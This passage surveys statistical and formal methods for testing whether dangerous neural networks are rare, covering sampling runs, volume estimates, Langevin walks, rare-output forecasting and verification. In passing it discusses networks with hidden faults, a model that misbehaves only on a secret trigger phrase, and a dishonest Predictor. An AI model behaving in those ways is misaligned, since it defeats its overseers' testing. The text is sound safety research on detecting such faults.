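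Suppose someone claims that at most one network in a billion in a certain loss band is dangerous. If a tester draws 1,000 networks at random from that band and finds a dangerous one, the claim is almost certainly false, because the chance of finding one would be at most one in a million if it were true. If all 1,000 are harmless, the 3/n rule shows only that the dangerous share is below about 0.3%, which is three million times the claimed figure. Because R_shell is the maximum over all the bands, one bad band is enough to refute a claim that it is small, but a certificate has to cover every band.

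A dangerous network found by random draw is evidence of how common such networks are, but one found by deliberate search shows only that they exist. Its existence refutes a claim that they are excluded entirely, but not a claim that they are rare. Even refuting the claim of rarity wouldn't show that training is unsafe, because the theorem gives only an upper limit, and training might avoid the dangerous networks even in a band that contains many.

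The tester also has to recognise a dangerous network. Bengio and colleagues define danger in terms of the exact posterior Pₙ, which nobody can compute for a realistic dataset. A real test would therefore need a stand-in for that definition, such as a simulated deployment or a simpler fault that a program can detect, and its result would be reliable only to the extent that the stand-in matches the definition.

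### Repeating the training run

The most direct test is to train many networks from different random starts and check each one. This estimates the probability of a dangerous result without needing a value for R_shell or C_bad. By the 3/n rule, setting an upper limit of one in a million on this probability takes about three million runs with no dangerous networks. Mingard and colleagues typically trained between 10,000 and a million small networks for each estimate. A million runs with no dangerous networks would give a limit of three in a million.

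Developers usually train a frontier model only once. One clean run shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most 95%, since a procedure that failed more often would pass a single test less than 5% of the time. Developers could afford to train millions of small models, but the limit would then apply only to small models, and they would need a separate argument that the failure rate doesn't rise with size. If the check detects only one dangerous network in ten, the test would need thirty million runs instead of three million.

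Refuting the claim takes far fewer runs than confirming it. If the true rate were one in a million, 100 runs would produce a dangerous network only 0.01% of the time, so finding one in 100 runs would be strong evidence against the claim.

### Counting networks at each loss

Drawing random weights and sorting them by loss works only for high-loss bands, because random networks almost never have a low loss. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which Pakman and colleagues used to count networks by training and test accuracy, can reach much rarer ones. Physicists call such a count a *density of states*. For a safety claim, the count would be g(J, a), the number of networks with loss J and danger a, and then

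R_shell = the largest value, over all J, of Σ g(J, a) for a > A_safe, divided by Σ g(J, a) for all a

Here A_safe is the limit above which a network counts as dangerous.

The computation takes a lot of computing time even for very small networks. Pakman and colleagues report running times of 274 to 645 hours for training sets of 300 and 600 images, on workstations with four or six GPUs. Their binary networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights. Doubling the number of weights multiplied the running time by 1.4 to 2.1.

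Each copy of the program took between 412 million and 969 million steps and measured the network's accuracy at every step. Measuring how dangerous the network is would take longer. If each step required a one-second simulated deployment, 412 million steps would take 13 years.

Pakman and colleagues wanted to know how well a typical network generalises, so a narrow range of test accuracies was enough. Dangerous networks would presumably lie far from the typical ones, and the algorithm's random walk would have to reach them. If it never did, the counts could appear to have settled while leaving out every dangerous network. The algorithm provably converges, but Pakman and colleagues warn that it may need extremely long runs.

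### The volume around one network

A cheaper approach starts from one trained network and estimates how much of the weight space around it behaves in nearly the same way. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, do this as follows:

1. They pick a random direction in weight space.
2. They find how far the weights can move in that direction before the network's predictions differ from the original ones by an average of 0.01 nats (measured by KL divergence).
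3. They repeat this for many directions, usually 100, and combine the distances into a volume. They weight the volume by the initialisation distribution, so that it equals the probability of drawing such a network at random.

In n dimensions, the volume depends on the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance from the centre to the edge in a given direction, so a few long directions can dominate it. For example, an ellipse that extends 10 units from its centre along one axis and 0.1 units along the other has an average r² of 1, but r² in a typical direction is only about 0.02. Half of the average comes from the 0.6% of directions closest to the long axis. With millions of weights, the simple estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

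Scherlis and Belrose improve the volume estimate by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. The Adam optimiser already stores the information needed to guess which directions are flat. Their estimator is correct on average and never negative, so it has at most a 10% chance of being at least ten times too large. Underestimates are much more likely, so a larger estimate is usually better, but it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

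The largest network they measured was Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights. They put the probability of randomly drawing it, or a network that behaves almost identically, at about one in 10^360,000,000. An error of only 0.001% in that exponent would change the probability by a factor of 10³⁶⁰⁰. If dangerous networks were a billion times rarer than harmless ones, the difference would be a factor of only 10⁹, which is far too small for this method to detect at present.

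Large differences are easier to see. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network with 3.4 million weights normally, and another that was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but by the end of training the second network had the smaller volume. The difference was visible even on training images where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. This is encouraging for detecting hidden faults, as Scherlis and Belrose hope to do, but the test needed an ordinary network for comparison, and the faulty network had the larger volume for much of training.

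The volume around one network is also only part of its loss band. Fan and colleagues, who used a similar estimator, point out that it counts only weights that a straight line from the centre can reach without leaving the region. They add that many small regions may together be larger than one big one. So a tiny volume around one dangerous network doesn't show that dangerous networks are rare.

### Random walks through the weights

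Bengio and colleagues also suggest *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which adds random noise to gradient descent. With learning rate η, each step is

w ← w − (η/2) · ∇U(w) + √η · ξ

U(w) is the total training loss minus the log of the prior density, and ξ is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. With very small steps and unlimited time, the walk visits weights in proportion to their Bayesian posterior density, which is proportional to e^(−U). The fraction of time it spends on dangerous networks would then estimate their share of the posterior.

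The walk can take too long to be practical. If a ridge of higher loss separates two regions, the expected time to cross it grows roughly exponentially with the height of the ridge in U. With a million training examples, a ridge of just 0.01 nats per example has a height of 10,000, so the walk would need on the order of e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Scherlis and Belrose therefore say that the method samples the posterior in principle, but only over unrealistically long times. A walk that starts at the trained network explores its surroundings and may never reach a dangerous region elsewhere at the same loss. Repeatedly finding dangerous networks nearby is evidence that they are not rare, but finding none is only weak evidence about the rest of the band.

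Langevin walks could also measure volumes. *Thermodynamic integration* runs a series of walks in which the loss counts with a weight β, from 0 (the prior) to 1 (the posterior), and uses

ln P(D) = −∫₀¹ (average total loss at weight β) dβ

The left side is the log of the marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is a volume if the likelihood is 1 for networks that fit and 0 for the others. Scherlis and Belrose think that a method of this kind might be accurate enough to check their own estimates, though much slower. Every walk in the series would have to settle first, so ridges would cause the same problem.

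### Searching for a dangerous network

An adversarial search trains a network to be dangerous while keeping its ordinary loss within a chosen band. Such a search produced Scherlis and Belrose's faulty image network, which fitted the training data but did badly on other images. These searches will often succeed, because networks flexible enough to memorise random labels can probably also learn a fault that the training loss hardly measures. One success therefore doesn't refute the claim that R_shell is small. Bengio and colleagues would count the claim as refuted if a search found *many* dangerous Predictors in a narrow band, but someone would still have to compare the volume of those Predictors with the band's.

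For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether features that training responds to, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss, predict danger among networks with similar losses. If one network in 10,000 is dangerous overall, but one in 100 of those with low curvature is, an optimiser that strongly favours low curvature could multiply the dangerous share by up to 100.

Researchers would need enough dangerous networks to find a pattern, so they would have to use a more common fault as a proxy. A strong pattern would be a warning about C_bad. Finding no pattern would be weaker evidence, because some untested feature or combination of features might still predict danger.

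### Estimating rare outputs

A developer who trains only one network may care more about what that network will do than about how often training goes wrong. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and single-token outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions. They limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs.

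*Importance sampling* did best. It draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the output is more common, and weights each input that produces the output by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million, and 10% of the altered inputs produce it, each with a ratio of 1/100,000. The estimate is then 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. But if none of the sampled inputs produce the output, the estimate is zero, whether the true probability is zero or one in a billion.

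Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. One of their methods uses a similar idea. It records the model's last internal state on 65,536 inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part to produce about 4.3 billion artificial states. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts are independent, which may be badly wrong for a network that reacts to a particular combination of signals.

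*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without using sample inputs. The algorithm starts from a bell curve over inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the distribution of the signals inside the network. It tracks averages, covariances, and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. In tests on networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases with an error more than 100 times smaller. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

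The accompanying theorem limits the squared error averaged over random networks. If that average were one in a million, one network in a million could still have a squared error of 1. Dangerous networks are presumed to be rare exceptions of this kind. The theorem also doesn't cover trained networks.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p that a full-size language model would show a given harmful behaviour in response to each test query, even if it refused nearly every time. They then extrapolated from the ten queries with the highest p to much larger numbers of queries, using a rule from extreme value theory that −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries. For example, if p is e⁻¹⁶ for the worst of 100 queries and e⁻⁸ for the worst of 1,000, then −ln p halves with each tenfold increase, so the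 forecast for the worst of 100,000 is e⁻², or about 14%.

In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, and the queries asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a release needs more safeguards, but they underestimate the risk too often to certify that a model is safe.

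The forecasts also assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, and that the network's behavior on the worst test queries partly indicates how it would behave on even worse ones. If a network misbehaves only when a query contains a secret phrase, tests without that phrase give no indication of the misbehavior.

### Excluding behaviour by construction

Hard exclusions need no experiment, because the architecture itself rules out the behaviour. For example, a network whose output depends only on the sum of its input bits cannot copy the first bit. The share of networks with that behaviour is zero before training, and no value of C_bad can raise it.

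A restricted output can limit harm in the same way. In Bengio and colleagues' example of a number that moves up or down by one, the code treats any forecast below 1/4 as 1/4 and any above 3/4 as 3/4, so the probability of an upward step stays between about 1/4 and 3/4. Even a dishonest Predictor can't raise the chance of ten upward steps in a row above (3/4)¹⁰, or about 5.6%.

A designer can build in a symmetry by averaging. If Q(up | z) is the network's forecast when the number is z, the system can release

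Q′(up | z) = ½ · [Q(up | z) + 1 − Q(up | −z)]

The released forecasts for z and −z then always add up to one. If the network gives 0.7 at +3 and 0.6 at −3, the system releases 0.55 and 0.45. The system can't push towards +5 from every starting point, whatever the network's weights.

Bengio and colleagues want training itself to have this kind of symmetry. They say it would be difficult to test from outside, but expect developers could design a training objective that has it by definition. One suggestion is to block gradients so that errors in predicting the future can't change how the Predictor explains the past. Developers could confirm from the code that the gradients are blocked, but Bengio and colleagues haven't yet shown that blocking them satisfies their formal requirement.

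These proofs work for networks of any size, but only for behaviour that a designer can describe in terms of inputs and outputs. Harm to people depends on how they respond to many answers, and no simple symmetry rules it out.

### Proving properties of a trained network

*Formal verification* tries to prove that a particular network has a stated property on every input in a given set. With seven input bits, a program can run the network on all 128 inputs. For continuous inputs, a verifier can work layer by layer, calculating a range for each unit that contains every value the unit could take on inputs in the set.

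The ranges are always valid but can be too wide. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x), x lies between 0 and 1, and the network returns the first unit's value minus the second's. The output is always 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1 because the method uses each unit's range of 0 to 1 and ignores that their values are always equal. A verifier can get exact answers by treating each ReLU's active and inactive states as separate cases, but 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Verification tools avoid checking most of these combinations and have handled image networks with millions of weights, though mostly for narrow properties, such as whether a tiny change to one particular picture can alter its label.

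A proof also needs a formal definition of the property. Wu and Hilton suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs. This is precise, but the proof would have to cover GPT-4's behavior as well, and GPT-4's mistakes about what counts as a bug would become part of the definition. If the proof succeeds, the developer no longer needs to know how rarely training produces networks without the property.

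The table compares the methods. Its last column gives the largest scale among the examples above.

| Method | What it can refute | What it can certify | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training runs | A low failure rate, with a few bad runs | A failure rate below about 3/n for the same procedure, if the check catches every failure | A million small image networks (Mingard and colleagues) |
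| Density of states | A small R_shell, if the counts are accurate | Nothing without a limit on the error of the counts | 151,862 binary weights and 600 images (Pakman and colleagues) |
| Volume around one network | Rarity, if the volume of the whole band is known | Nothing about the rest of the band | 31 million weights (Scherlis and Belrose) |
| Langevin walks | Rarity near the starting network | Nothing about regions the walk doesn't reach | Only proposed for this purpose (Bengio and colleagues) |
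| Adversarial search | A hard exclusion | Nothing | 3.4 million weights (Scherlis and Belrose) |
| Importance sampling of inputs | The claim that one network gives an output very rarely | Nothing if it finds no such input | Four-layer transformers (Wu and Hilton) |
| Estimates without samples | Nothing conclusive about a single network | Average accuracy over random networks | Four hidden layers of 256 units (Wu and colleagues) |
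| Extrapolation from the worst queries | Nothing conclusive, but it can warn of likely failures | Nothing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to 90,000 queries (Jones and colleagues) |
| Exclusion by construction | Not a test | Simple properties of every network with that design | Any size |
| Formal verification | A property, by finding a counterexample | A formal property of one network on a stated set of inputs | Millions of weights, for small changes to one image |
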